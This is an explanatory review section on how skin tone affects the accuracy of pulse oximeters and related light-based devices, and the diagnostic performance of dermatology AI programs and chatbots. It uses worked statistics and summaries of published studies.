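For LED fingertip oximeters, a skin tone effect at low oxygen is well established. Laboratory studies, the pig experiment and the larger hospital studies all found it in the same direction, and it has a physical explanation. Its size is not settled and probably has no single value, since it varies with the oximeter model, the patient's oxygen level and blood flow. These studies cannot be used to predict how a particular untested device will behave.

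### Jaundice meters, heart rate and cameras

Blaney and Fantini argue that the shift in wavelength could affect any method that infers the composition of tissue from the colors of light passing through skin. How far this applies depends on what the device measures. Three other common uses of light differ enough from oximetry that its error figures cannot be applied to them directly.

A jaundice meter rests on a newborn's skin and estimates bilirubin, the yellow pigment that builds up in jaundice, from the light the skin reflects. Bilirubin and melanin both absorb blue light. By Blaney and Fantini's formula, melanin absorbs about 3.5 times as strongly at 460 nanometers (blue) as at 660 (red). The bilirubin in skin does not pulse, so the meter cannot use the heartbeat to separate it from melanin. It has to estimate melanin's share of the absorption another way, for instance by measuring a second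 color of light. If that estimate is poor, the reading could be too high or too low, so the oximeter's tendency to read high on dark skin does not predict the direction of the jaundice meter's error. The right check is to compare the meter's readings with blood tests of bilirubin in newborns of different skin tones.

Wrist heart-rate sensors should be less vulnerable to the shift in wavelength because they need only the timing of the ripple. But many of them use green light, which melanin absorbs about twice as strongly as red. On dark skin, the likely error is therefore a missed or miscounted beat, especially during movement, rather than a constant offset. Studies of these sensors should report how often they fail to give a reading, as well as the error in the readings they give. An accurate heart rate on dark skin is also not evidence that the same watch measures oxygen accurately.

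Camera-based systems estimate vital signs from video, usually of the face, by detecting the tiny change in skin color at each heartbeat. Because they have no lamp pressed against the skin, this signal is faint and room lighting affects it. For heart rate, the main concern is again a weak signal. Oxygen readings have a further problem, because each of a camera's color channels collects a wide range of wavelengths, typically wider than an oximeter LED's band. In Blaney and Fantini's simulation, error grew with the width of the band, which suggests that the shift would affect cameras more than clips. But their model describes light passing through a finger, so this prediction still has to be tested for cameras, and measuring the size of any effect requires video of people with measured skin tones and blood samples.

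## Why a small average error means many more missed cases

The differences in mean error between skin tones are mostly small, at around one percentage point. For a patient whose SaO2 is 98%, an extra point on the display probably does no harm. But people usually use an oximeter to decide something, such as whether to call a doctor, and the decision depends on whether the reading is above or below a threshold.

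Measurement accuracy is how close the readings come to SaO2, as described by mean error, scatter and A_RMS. Diagnostic accuracy is how often the readings put people on the correct side of a threshold, as described by the false negative rate and specificity. An offset that barely changes measurement accuracy can make diagnostic accuracy much worse.

### The same device in two groups

The English health service gave oximeters to people who were ill with COVID-19 at home. It told them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less and to go to an emergency department at 92% or less. Suppose 1,000 of these people have a true SaO2 of exactly 91%. All of them need help, so a reading above 94% is a miss. Suppose the device's errors follow a bell curve with a scatter of 2.5 points.

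If the device has no mean error, its readings center on 91%. The threshold is 3 points higher, which is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 standard deviations. About 11.5% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the device misses about 115 people. Now suppose the device reads 1.5 points too high on average for another 1,000 people with the same SaO2. Their readings center on 92.5%, so the threshold is only 0.6 standard deviations above the center. About 27.4% of the curve lies above the threshold, so the device misses about 274 people.

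The offset has far less effect on A_RMS, which rises from 2.5 to √(1.5² + 2.5²), or about 2.9. The FDA's limit is 3%, so the device would pass in both groups. The miss rate changes much more because many readings lie close to the threshold, and a small shift moves many of them across it.

### Why a different threshold does not close the gap

One remedy is to tell everyone to seek help at a higher reading, say 96%, and accept more false alarms. The table adds people with an SaO2 of 96%, who are well enough to stay at home, and keeps the scatter at 2.5 points.

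| Seek help at or below | Missed cases, no mean error | Missed cases, mean error +1.5 | False alarms, no mean error | False alarms, mean error +1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | 34% | 58% | 5% | 1% |
| 94% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| 96% | 2% | 8% | 50% | 27% |

Raising the threshold to 96% nearly eliminates misses in the group for which the device has no mean error, but half of the people who are well then get a false alarm. Lowering it to 92% prevents almost all of those false alarms, but the device then misses a third of the sick people in one group and more than half in the other. No single threshold makes the device perform equally well in both groups.

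If the people with the 1.5-point offset sought help at 95.5%, their miss rate and false alarm rate would in theory match those of the other group at 94%. But setting a separate threshold requires knowing the offset, which varies by patient and device.

The same offset multiplies the misses by 1.7 at a threshold of 92%, by 2.4 at 94% and by 3.5 at 96%. The ratio is largest where misses are rarest, so a report that darker-skinned people are "three times as likely" to be missed is hard to interpret without the underlying miss rates.

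### Occult hypoxemia in hospital records

A widely discussed University of Michigan study from late 2020 used the records of adults who received extra oxygen at the university's hospital between January and July of that year. It matched each SpO2 reading with an SaO2 from blood drawn within ten minutes of it, and counted occult hypoxemia when SpO2 was between 92% and 96% but SaO2 was below 88%. Among readings in that SpO2 range, 88 of 749 from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%) were cases of occult hypoxemia. Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation hardly changed the result. In older records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the shares were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients.

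These percentages are the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, not false negative rates, which are the share of people with hypoxemia whom the device missed. The percentages also depend on how common hypoxemia is. If the Black patients in these hospitals had low oxygen more often, their percentage would have been higher even with an unbiased device.

The Michigan researchers calculated how well ranking patients by SpO2 separated those with an SaO2 below 88% from the rest, a measure that depends much less on how common such low oxygen levels are. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the score was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. Adding the same number to every reading would not change the ranking, so the lower score suggests that something besides a constant offset, such as greater scatter, made the device less useful for Black patients.

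The study used old records and patients' self-reported race, and it did not measure skin tone. Doctors tend to order arterial blood samples for patients they are worried about, so the percentages do not apply to everyone who wears an oximeter. A sick patient's oxygen can also change within ten minutes.

Later studies of hospital records mostly share these weaknesses, but they agree that occult hypoxemia is more common in Black patients than in White patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) pooled 15 studies with 207,464 patients and found it 1.67 times as common when counting patients and 2.31 times as common when counting readings. The rates varied so much that a new, similar study of Black patients could plausibly find anything from 1% to 52%. The studies used different cutoffs, and the review accepted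 any SpO2 above 88% as reassuring. All 15 studies took place in hospitals.

Benner and colleagues tested whether mean error and scatter are enough to produce a gap of this size. They took the pooled mean error and scatter for each group from that review and calculated, for any given reading,

z = (SpO2 − 88 − mean error) / scatter

The estimated risk that SaO2 is below 88% is the share of a bell curve that lies above z. For a reading of 94%, z is (94 − 88 − 1.16) / 4.48 = 1.08 for Black patients and 1.46 for White patients, which gives risks of 14% and 7%. Across all readings from 92% to 100%, the risks were 5.4% and 2.6%, a ratio of 2.1.

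By the same formula, at a reading of 94%, giving White patients the higher mean error alone would raise their risk from 7% to about 10%, and giving them the greater scatter alone would raise it to about 11%. A manufacturer that recalibrated its device to remove the extra mean error would therefore close only about half the gap. The absolute risks are rough, because the formula ignores how rare very low oxygen is among patients with normal readings.

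Checking an oximeter once against a blood sample, and trusting it afterward if the two agree, works less well for Black patients than for White patients, according to *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which covers general wards in US veterans' hospitals. After a close match, a later normal reading gave some reassurance that a White patient's SaO2 was not below 88%, but it gave less reassurance for a Black patient.

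### EXAKT: five home oximeters on measured skin

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (EXAKT), an English study of home oximeters published in the BMJ in January 2026, avoided several of these problems. The researchers planned it in advance, measured skin color with an instrument and chose the oximeters themselves. Between June 2022 and August 2024 they recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, deliberately including more people with darker skin than a random sample would contain. Of the adults recruited, 150 had an ITA below −30° on the back of the hand.

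Each unit received two of five fingertip models that the health service had supplied for home use. Staff put both on the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and immediately drew arterial blood. They repeated this over 24 hours for each patient, producing 11,018 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2. The researchers then estimated each model's performance for a patient with a typical dark skin tone (an ITA of −44°) and one with a typical light skin tone (46°) at the same SaO2.

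The extra 0.6 to 1.5 points on dark skin had a large effect on diagnosis. When a threshold of 94% was used to find patients with an SaO2 of 92% or less, the false negative rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high on dark skin as on light skin, a gap of 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points. The model with the most misses had a false negative rate of 26.9% on light skin and 62.2% on dark skin, so most of the low oxygen levels in a typical dark-skinned patient would have gone unnoticed. It had the smallest ratio but the largest absolute gap. The model with the fewest misses on light skin had a rate of 1.2% there and about 8% on dark skin, a much larger ratio but far fewer missed cases.

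The choice of model mattered at least as much as skin tone. The lowest miss rate on dark skin was 7.6%, while the worst model missed 26.9% of cases on light skin. The models that missed the smallest share of cases did so largely because they read low for everyone, and they also gave the most false alarms. Every model gave false alarms less often on dark skin than on light skin, as in the worked example.

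A_RMS showed no consistent pattern across skin tones. Scatter made up most of it, and each model read too high at low SaO2 and too low at high SaO2. Suppose a device reads 1 point high on light skin at an SaO2 of 90% and 2 points low at 97%. If dark skin adds a point to every reading, the error grows to 2 points at 90% and shrinks to 1 point at 97%. Two-thirds of the blood samples in EXAKT had an SaO2 above 94%, where the upward shift on dark skin brought readings closer to the truth, so a summary of all the readings would tend to miss the harm at low SaO2. The researchers argue that the rules should judge diagnostic accuracy more strictly, since the FDA's draft margins would accept an offset of the size they found.

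These results are strong evidence about the devices but weaker evidence about how often they would miss low oxygen in people at home. Patients on ventilators often have poor blood flow to the fingers, which can widen the gap, so it may be smaller in someone with warm hands. But trained staff placed the oximeters and waited for them to settle, which an ill person alone at home may not do. Only 16% of the blood samples had an SaO2 of 92% or less, and just 95 of 5,656 were below 88%. Estimates of occult hypoxemia tended to rise with darker skin but were too imprecise to show reliably how large the increase was. The researchers did not test the larger monitors that hospitals use, so the results do not apply to those monitors.

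### From a wrong reading to late treatment

A missed case harms a patient only if a correct reading would have led someone to act. The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful test case because many hospitals used an oxygen saturation below 94% as the criterion for giving the drugs remdesivir and dexamethasone.

Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, used records from 186 hospitals owned by one US company. To study treatment, they selected 8,635 patients who arrived with an oximeter reading of 94% or more without extra oxygen and later had a blood sample. They counted a need for treatment as unrecognized when the first oxygen saturation measured in blood (SaO2) was below 94% but the oximeter showed 94% or more. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, the odds of an unrecognized need were 46% higher for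 Black patients and 18% higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients.

Patients whose need went unrecognized received their first dose after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for patients whose need the oximeter had shown. The medians for unrecognized and recognized need were 9.5 and 7.4 hours among Black patients and 7.1 and 7.2 hours among White patients, but the difference between the races could easily be chance. The study includes only patients who had a blood sample, which could itself reveal the oximeter's error. People who never had one may have waited longer or gone without treatment, but this is an inference that the records can't confirm.

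White patients made up over 43% of the people whose need went unrecognized, and nearly a third of those who had at least one episode of occult hypoxemia in the study's larger group of 24,504. An oximeter that reads high harms patients of any skin tone, but skin tone affects how often it reads high.

The evidence on later outcomes is harder to interpret. Patients whose need went unrecognized had 2.4 times the odds of returning to the hospital within 30 days. A 48-minute delay seems too short to explain that, and Fawzy and colleagues say it is unclear whether late treatment was the cause. The same patients were slightly less likely to die in the hospital, although the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that they were less ill to begin with, since an oximeter is most likely to miss a need for treatment when SaO2 is just below 94%.

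An earlier analysis of hospital records, which used the stricter SaO2 cutoff of 88%, suggested the opposite. Patients with hidden hypoxemia had organ failure scores similar to those of other patients when their blood was drawn, but later had worse organ function and died in the hospital more often. Neither analysis can show that the wrong reading caused the outcome, because hidden hypoxemia may also be a sign of poor circulation, and patients with poor circulation do worse anyway. Only four of the 15 studies in the review by Parr and colleagues looked at outcomes by race. The reviewers conclude that Black patients with undetected hypoxemia "may" receive poorer treatment than White patients with the same condition, and they use "may" only for low-certainty evidence.

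Unequal care also has causes unrelated to oximeters. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Receipt of Medications for Treatment of COVID-19* gives US figures for March 2020 to August 2021. Averaged over the months, Black patients received monoclonal antibodies 22% less often than White patients, and Hispanic patients received them 58% less often than non-Hispanic patients. Doctors gave these antibodies mainly to people outside the hospital who did not need oxygen, so a falsely high reading would not have ruled anyone out. The gap between Black and White patients was much smaller for the two drugs that depended on oxygen levels. Black patients received dexamethasone about 2% less often, which could be chance, and remdesivir about 9% more often. These figures show only who eventually got each drug, so oximeter errors could still have delayed treatment by a few hours. But the figures make it unlikely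 that those errors account for much of the overall difference in COVID-19 treatment.

### Sleep apnea, where the size of a drop matters

In sleep apnea, breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Clinics grade it by the number of events per hour of sleep. Under a common rule, a partial reduction in airflow counts only if the oximeter also shows oxygen falling by at least 4 percentage points. An oximeter can miss these events if it reads high by a larger margin as oxygen falls, as the laboratory studies found on dark skin. If it read 1.0 point high at an SaO2 of 95% and 1.6 points high at 91%, a true fall of 4 points would appear as 3.4, and the event would not count. An oximeter that read 2 points high at every oxygen level would still measure the fall correctly, because the error would cancel when the clinic subtracted one reading from another.

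In November 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported findings that fit this pattern. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), they reanalyzed sleep recordings from two large US studies of heart health, identified breathing events from airflow alone, and checked how many also met the 4% rule. The share was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. They found no comparable gap when they scored events by the change in heart rate instead. In Black participants, severity measured by heart rate was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while severity measured by oxygen was not clearly associated with them.

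The gap appeared in two separate groups of people, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The oximeter as its cause is still only an inference. The comparison was by race, and nobody drew arterial blood during the night, so smaller readings could partly reflect smaller true falls in oxygen. The heart rate result is evidence against fewer or milder breathing disturbances, but a person's heart can respond to an event that lowers oxygen only a little. Ali Azarbarzin, the study's first author, wants more accurate measurements rather than separate diagnostic thresholds by race.

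One study found no sign that oximeter bias causes Black patients to lose a sleep apnea diagnosis. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,354 overnight sleep studies at another Boston hospital. It looked for patients who qualified under a looser rule, which accepts a 3-point fall in oxygen or a brief awakening, but not under the 4% rule. If oximeters were hiding falls in oxygen, a larger share of Black patients should have been in this group. It included 10.3% of Black patients and 11.9% of White patients, and adjusting for weight, age and other illnesses did not reveal a gap.

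The comparison may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of oximeter errors. The looser rule also uses the oximeter, so an error could affect both. The Black patients had more severe apnea on average, with about 20 events an hour under the 4% rule against 14 for White patients. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that this could have kept them above the usual diagnostic threshold of 5 events an hour despite any oximeter error. If an oximeter missed a fifth of the events, a patient with 20 an hour would still register 16 and be diagnosed, but a patient with 6 would register 4.8 and not be diagnosed. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, uses only the 4% rule, so that patient could also lose coverage for treatment.

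## How image-based diagnosis performs on darker skin

An oximeter's errors on dark skin come from melanin's effect on red light, and for most devices they are in the same direction. In contrast, a program that diagnoses from photographs can do worse on dark skin than on light skin with one disease and equally well on both with another, and two programs can differ on the same photographs. A manufacturer therefore can't correct the errors by subtracting the same amount from every score.

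Several causes may contribute to lower accuracy on darker skin. Training photographs of dark skin are scarce. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (Shabu, Ansari and Aslam, 2026) reports that light skin makes up more than 70% of 17,728 images from the widely used ISIC archive, and dark skin less than 8%. Diseases also look different on dark skin. Redness, a main visual sign of infection, often appears purple, brown or gray on Fitzpatrick types V and VI, according to *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026). The diagnoses attached to training photographs can also be wrong. Dermatologists often supply these diagnoses, and *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) reports that they are less accurate on images of dark skin.

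Photographic exposure matters too. When Attia and Mukherjee computed ITA from the skin around each lesion, many images were classified as "dark" because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself, so they abandoned the measure. Finally, dark-skinned patients may have different diseases from those in the training data, though researchers disagree most about this cause.

### Three collections of test images

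Researchers who compare results by skin tone rely heavily on three public collections.

| Collection | Size | Who took the photographs | Source of the diagnosis | Source of the skin type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) | 656 images | Clinic staff at Stanford | Biopsy | Clinic notes, checked by two dermatologists |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 images | Contributors to online dermatology atlases | The atlas's own label | People looking at the image |
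| SCIN | 5,033 cases | Patients, mostly with phones | One to three dermatologists looking at the photographs | The patient |

Biopsy is the strongest reference standard of the three. But doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them, so the harmless lesions in DDI are ones that looked suspicious, and programs probably score lower on DDI than they would on ordinary moles.

Fitzpatrick17k, which Groh and colleagues published in 2021, has nearly 17,000 images, but many of its cancer diagnoses were not confirmed by biopsy. People rated the skin types by eye from the images, so the ratings also depend on the lighting in each picture.

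SCIN's photographs come closest to those a consumer app would receive. Its organizers recruited contributors through web search advertisements in 2023, and the images show ordinary rashes and infections as well as growths. However, the diagnoses are uncertain. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, took 78 SCIN cases, each reviewed by three dermatologists, and compared each dermatologist's diagnoses with those of the other two. One dermatologist's first choice matched the other two's combined first choice only 29% of the time, though at least one of the listed diagnoses overlapped in 74% of comparisons. These cases were harder than average, but when experts disagree this often, an accuracy gap of a few points between skin tones could reflect whose diagnosis was treated as correct.

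### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

DDI began with biopsied lesions from Stanford patients who described themselves as Black. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) matched each lesion on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) with one on light skin (types I and II). The matched lesions had the same diagnosis where possible and came from patients of the same gender and similar age. They also came from the same three-year period, because phone cameras were improving. This produced 207 images of dark skin and 208 of light skin. The 2022 version added types III and IV, which raised the total from 440 images to 656 and left the sizes of the light and dark groups unchanged.

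The researchers tested three programs that sort lesions into benign and malignant. ModelDerm is an online program trained on images of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm is a rebuilt version of a well-known Stanford program from 2017. The third, HAM 10000, is named after its training set of 10,015 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin. Training data for DeepDerm and HAM 10000 came mostly from white patients.

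The main measure was AUC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table also shows how many cancers each program caught at the decision threshold its developers had chosen. These counts are calculated from the published sensitivities.

| Program | AUC on its original test | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers caught, light skin | Cancers caught, dark skin |
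| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelDerm | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 20 of 49 | 6 of 48 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 34 of 49 | 11 of 48 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | very few | very few |

On dark skin, DeepDerm ranked lesions no better than chance and missed 77% of cancers, compared with 31% on light skin. HAM 10000 had the best AUC on both skin tones but caught only about 4% of cancers overall, because the threshold that worked on its own test images labeled nearly every lesion in DDI benign.

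Most of the loss of accuracy occurred even on light skin. DeepDerm's AUC fell by 0.27 between its original test and the light-skinned DDI images, and by a further 0.11 between light and dark skin. Rare diseases account for some of the fall. When Daneshjou and colleagues included only common diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark), while DeepDerm's and HAM 10000's remained (0.64 against 0.55, and 0.75 against about 0.63). ModelDerm was trained on more varied patients than the other two, which fits the view that the gap comes from missing images of dark skin. This evidence is weak because it covers only three programs and fewer than 50 cancers per group.

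### Doctors who receive AI advice

Many products are meant to advise doctors, so the accuracy of the doctor and the program together also matters. Groh and colleagues' *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024) tested this in an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. The participants viewed images from a set of 364 covering 46 skin diseases and could give several possible diagnoses for each. Without help, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary care physicians 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin.

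The researchers then supplied suggestions from a program they had designed to be fair across skin tones. Accuracy rose by more than a third in both groups of doctors, but among the primary care physicians the gap between light and dark skin widened. A program that is equally accurate across skin tones can therefore still leave doctors less accurate on dark skin. One possible reason is that doctors who have seen few rashes on dark skin find it harder to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The doctors in the experiment saw only single photographs and could not question or examine a patient, so their low scores are weak evidence of their accuracy in a clinic.

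### Recent programs and general chatbots

Newer programs still perform worse on darker skin, on average. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled six studies that reported results by skin tone and found an AUC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. Type IV is often light brown, so the pooled figure may understate the gap for types V and VI. The paper also found a lower AUC in smartphone studies (0.81) than in specialist clinics (0.90), so where a program is used may matter about as much as skin tone.

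Many people now show a photograph to a chatbot instead of using a dedicated program. These chatbots use vision-language models, which take an image and text together and write an answer. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, submitted all 656 DDI images to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and March 2026. They asked for the three most likely diagnoses and gave 3 points if the biopsy diagnosis came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if absent. These are the average scores for cancers.

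| Chatbot | Types I–II (49 cancers) | Types III–IV (74 cancers) | Types V–VI (48 cancers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Gemini was clearly the better of the two overall, but it had no advantage on dark skin. It left the correct diagnosis off its list for 42 of the 97 cancers on skin types I–II and V–VI. Its average score of 2.10 on the 49 light-skin images means it scored on at least 35 of them and missed at most 14. It therefore missed at least 28 of the 48 cancers on dark skin, or 58%.

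A missed diagnosis in this sense isn't always a false negative, because naming the wrong cancer would still send most people to a doctor. ChatGPT listed at least one malignancy for 67% of the cancers but also for 57% of the benign lesions, and Gemini did so for 81% and 77%. Among benign lesions, ChatGPT's average score was slightly higher on dark skin than on light (1.02 against 0.78), though that difference could be due to chance. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so the absolute scores are probably out of date, but finding out whether the gap between light and dark skin has shrunk would require a new test.

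Some published percentages rest on very few images. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o, an older chatbot, listed melanoma as its top diagnosis for 100% of melanomas on types I–II, 29% on types III–IV and 43% on types V–VI. Its uncertainty ranges correspond to 5 of 5, 2 of 7 and 3 of 7 images, so one more correct answer would have raised the figure for types V–VI from 43% to 57%. When the researchers asked only whether a lesion was benign or malignant, they found no significant difference by skin tone.

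A system can also diagnose about equally well across skin tones but give worse treatment advice for darker skin. Mijares, Bisch and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, and Dermflow, a dermatology product that asks about the patient's history, on 87 images from SCIN and DDI, with 29 in each skin tone group. Dermflow's diagnostic accuracy was 86% on types I–II, 90% on III–IV and 83% on V–VI, and Claude's was 24%, 21% and 28%. The researchers then gave both systems the correct diagnosis and the history and asked for treatment plans. Two dermatologists rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them. Dermflow's average fell from 4.20 on the lightest skin to 3.47 on the darkest, and Claude's from 4.35 to 3.44.

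The equal diagnostic accuracy may not mean that the models read images equally well across skin tones. The researchers wrote one typical history for each disease and used it for every skin tone, so Dermflow may have reached many of its diagnoses mostly from the text. Claude saw only the pictures, but its accuracy was too low to leave much room for a gap between skin tones. The decline in the treatment plans came mainly from inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis, so a test that covered only skin cancer would have missed it.

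The choice of test images can change a result more than the choice of program. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SkinGPT-R1, a model with components that specialize by skin tone. On the ten most common diseases in Fitzpatrick17k, it correctly diagnosed 55% of images of type V skin and 55% of type VI. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, scored 31% and 28%, and GPT-4o mini scored 31% and 26%. SkinGPT-R1's weakest group was type I, at 41%. On DDI, its accuracy in its weakest group was only 7.1%. The researchers describe this as a fivefold improvement over a model that scored 1.4%, but it is still too low to be useful to people in that group.

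The size of the gap also varies between studies because they measure different things. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists judged the answers of SkinGPT-4, an earlier model, on 300 SCIN cases. The gap between the lightest and darkest skin was 10 points for diagnostic accuracy and 15 points for usefulness to the patient.

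### Missing images or unfamiliar diseases

Two groups of researchers argue that disease mix contributes more to poor performance on darker skin than the usual explanation, a shortage of dark skin images in the training data. A program trained mostly on moles and skin cancers will do badly on ringworm on skin of any color. If dark-skinned users more often have conditions that the training data lacks, the program will look biased by skin tone even if pigment has no effect on its accuracy.

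In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a Google program on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. The program suggests diagnoses from a list of 419, and the researchers counted it right if the dermatologists' top diagnosis was among its first three. It was right for 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the disease mix of the training data, accuracy rose to 84% and 79%. Errors were associated with the type of disease and with disagreement among dermatologists. The researchers detected no association between errors and age, sex or Fitzpatrick type.

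However, only 63 of the cases with a recorded skin type were type V or VI. At an accuracy near 74%, that gives a margin of uncertainty of about 11 percentage points either way, so a gap as large as the 10 points that Nijjer and colleagues measured could easily have gone unnoticed. The study is good evidence that disease mix affects accuracy, but it included too few cases of darker skin to show that skin tone does not.

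Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to measure both effects. They kept the weights of four neural networks fixed and fitted a simple classifier to the numbers each network computes from an image. One network was trained on ordinary photographs and then on skin cancer images. DermLIP and MONET were trained on broad dermatology collections, and DINOv3 only on ordinary photographs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each category so that a common category can't dominate.

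The study estimated the effect of disease by comparing results on skin cancer images with results on SCIN, whose conditions it grouped into seven categories. It estimated the effect of skin tone by comparing results across three skin type groups within DDI for classifying images as benign or malignant.

| Network | Skin cancer images | SCIN | Fall | Gap between skin type groups in DDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
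| Trained on skin cancer | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases reduce accuracy far more than skin tone does. The cancer-trained network's score of 0.21 supports this, since guessing among seven categories would give 0.14. They also checked whether the network could group the new diseases correctly but lacked names for them. For each image, they used the network's internal representation to find the ten most similar images and counted how many showed the same kind of condition. The share was 42 points above chance on cancer images but only 6 points above on SCIN, where DermLIP's was 23 points above. The cancer-trained network was barely separating conditions such as eczema and infection, so adding names would not have helped much.

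The other three rows support the conclusion much less. Their falls of 0.16 to 0.18 are about the size of their skin tone gaps, and for DINOv3 the skin tone gap is larger than the fall. The change in disease may not be the only cause of the falls, because the images also came from different cameras, dermatoscopes for the cancer images and patients' phones for the SCIN images. The tests also differ in their number of possible answers, two in one and seven in the other, so a point of balanced accuracy doesn't mean the same thing in each.

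The skin tone figures are also weak because the groups were small. Kunwor and colleagues had only 55 to 77 test images in each group, and they defined the gap as the best group's score minus the worst group's. That number is positive even if skin tone has no effect, because three noisy scores will differ by chance. About a quarter of DDI images show cancers, so each group would have had roughly 15 to 20 of them. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 0.12. The measured gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 are close to that, and the worst group was the lightest for the cancer-trained network and the darkest for DINOv3. The data are consistent with no skin tone effect, but the uncertainty ranges for three of the four networks also include gaps as large as 0.26 to 0.31. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the study was too small to support strong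 claims about the direction of the gap.

DDI, which researchers use to hold disease constant across skin tones, does so imperfectly. When Daneshjou and colleagues couldn't find an exact match on light skin, they accepted a different type of skin cancer. Patel Housley and colleagues noticed that DDI has no images of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, in skin types V and VI. The cancers on dark skin therefore differ from those on light skin and may be harder to identify, which could explain some of Gemini's steep drop in performance on dark skin.

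One small experiment suggests that equal numbers of training images may not close the gap. Aggarwal's 2021 study, *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one program on images of lighter skin and another on images of darker skin, each with 150 images of melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. According to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, the program trained on lighter skin still had higher sensitivity and specificity. If the result holds up, the cause may be that these cancers contrast less with dark skin or that the available photographs are worse. But 150 images is very few for training a neural network, and the result could be an accident of which photographs were available.

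### How a study could separate the two causes

A study can separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of disease only if it varies both at once. Suppose researchers test a program on four groups of patients and find these accuracies.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseases well covered in training | 80% | 72% |
| Diseases poorly covered in training | 45% | 30% |

In a hypothetical clinic, 80% of light-skinned patients but only 50% of dark-skinned patients have well-covered diseases. Diagnostic accuracy on light skin is 80% for well-covered diseases and 45% for others, while on dark skin it is 72% and 30%. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 45 = 73% for light skin and 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 30 = 51% for dark skin, a gap of 22 points. If the dark-skinned patients had the same mix of diseases as the light-skinned patients, accuracy for them would be 0.8 × 72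 + 0.2 × 30 = 64%. About 9 of the 22 points therefore come from skin tone and 13 from disease mix.

How the gap divides between skin tone and disease mix depends on which group's disease mix is used as the standard. If both groups had the disease mix of the dark-skinned patients, the score on light skin would be 62.5% and the gap from skin tone would be 11.5 points. The two estimates differ because darker skin lowers the score by 8 points on well-covered diseases and by 15 on the others. When two causes reinforce each other like this, there is no single answer to which one dominates, and a study that varies only one of them can't detect the interaction. Kunwor and colleagues say that measuring it would need a group of patients with skin tone and disease recorded together under one set of diagnostic labels.

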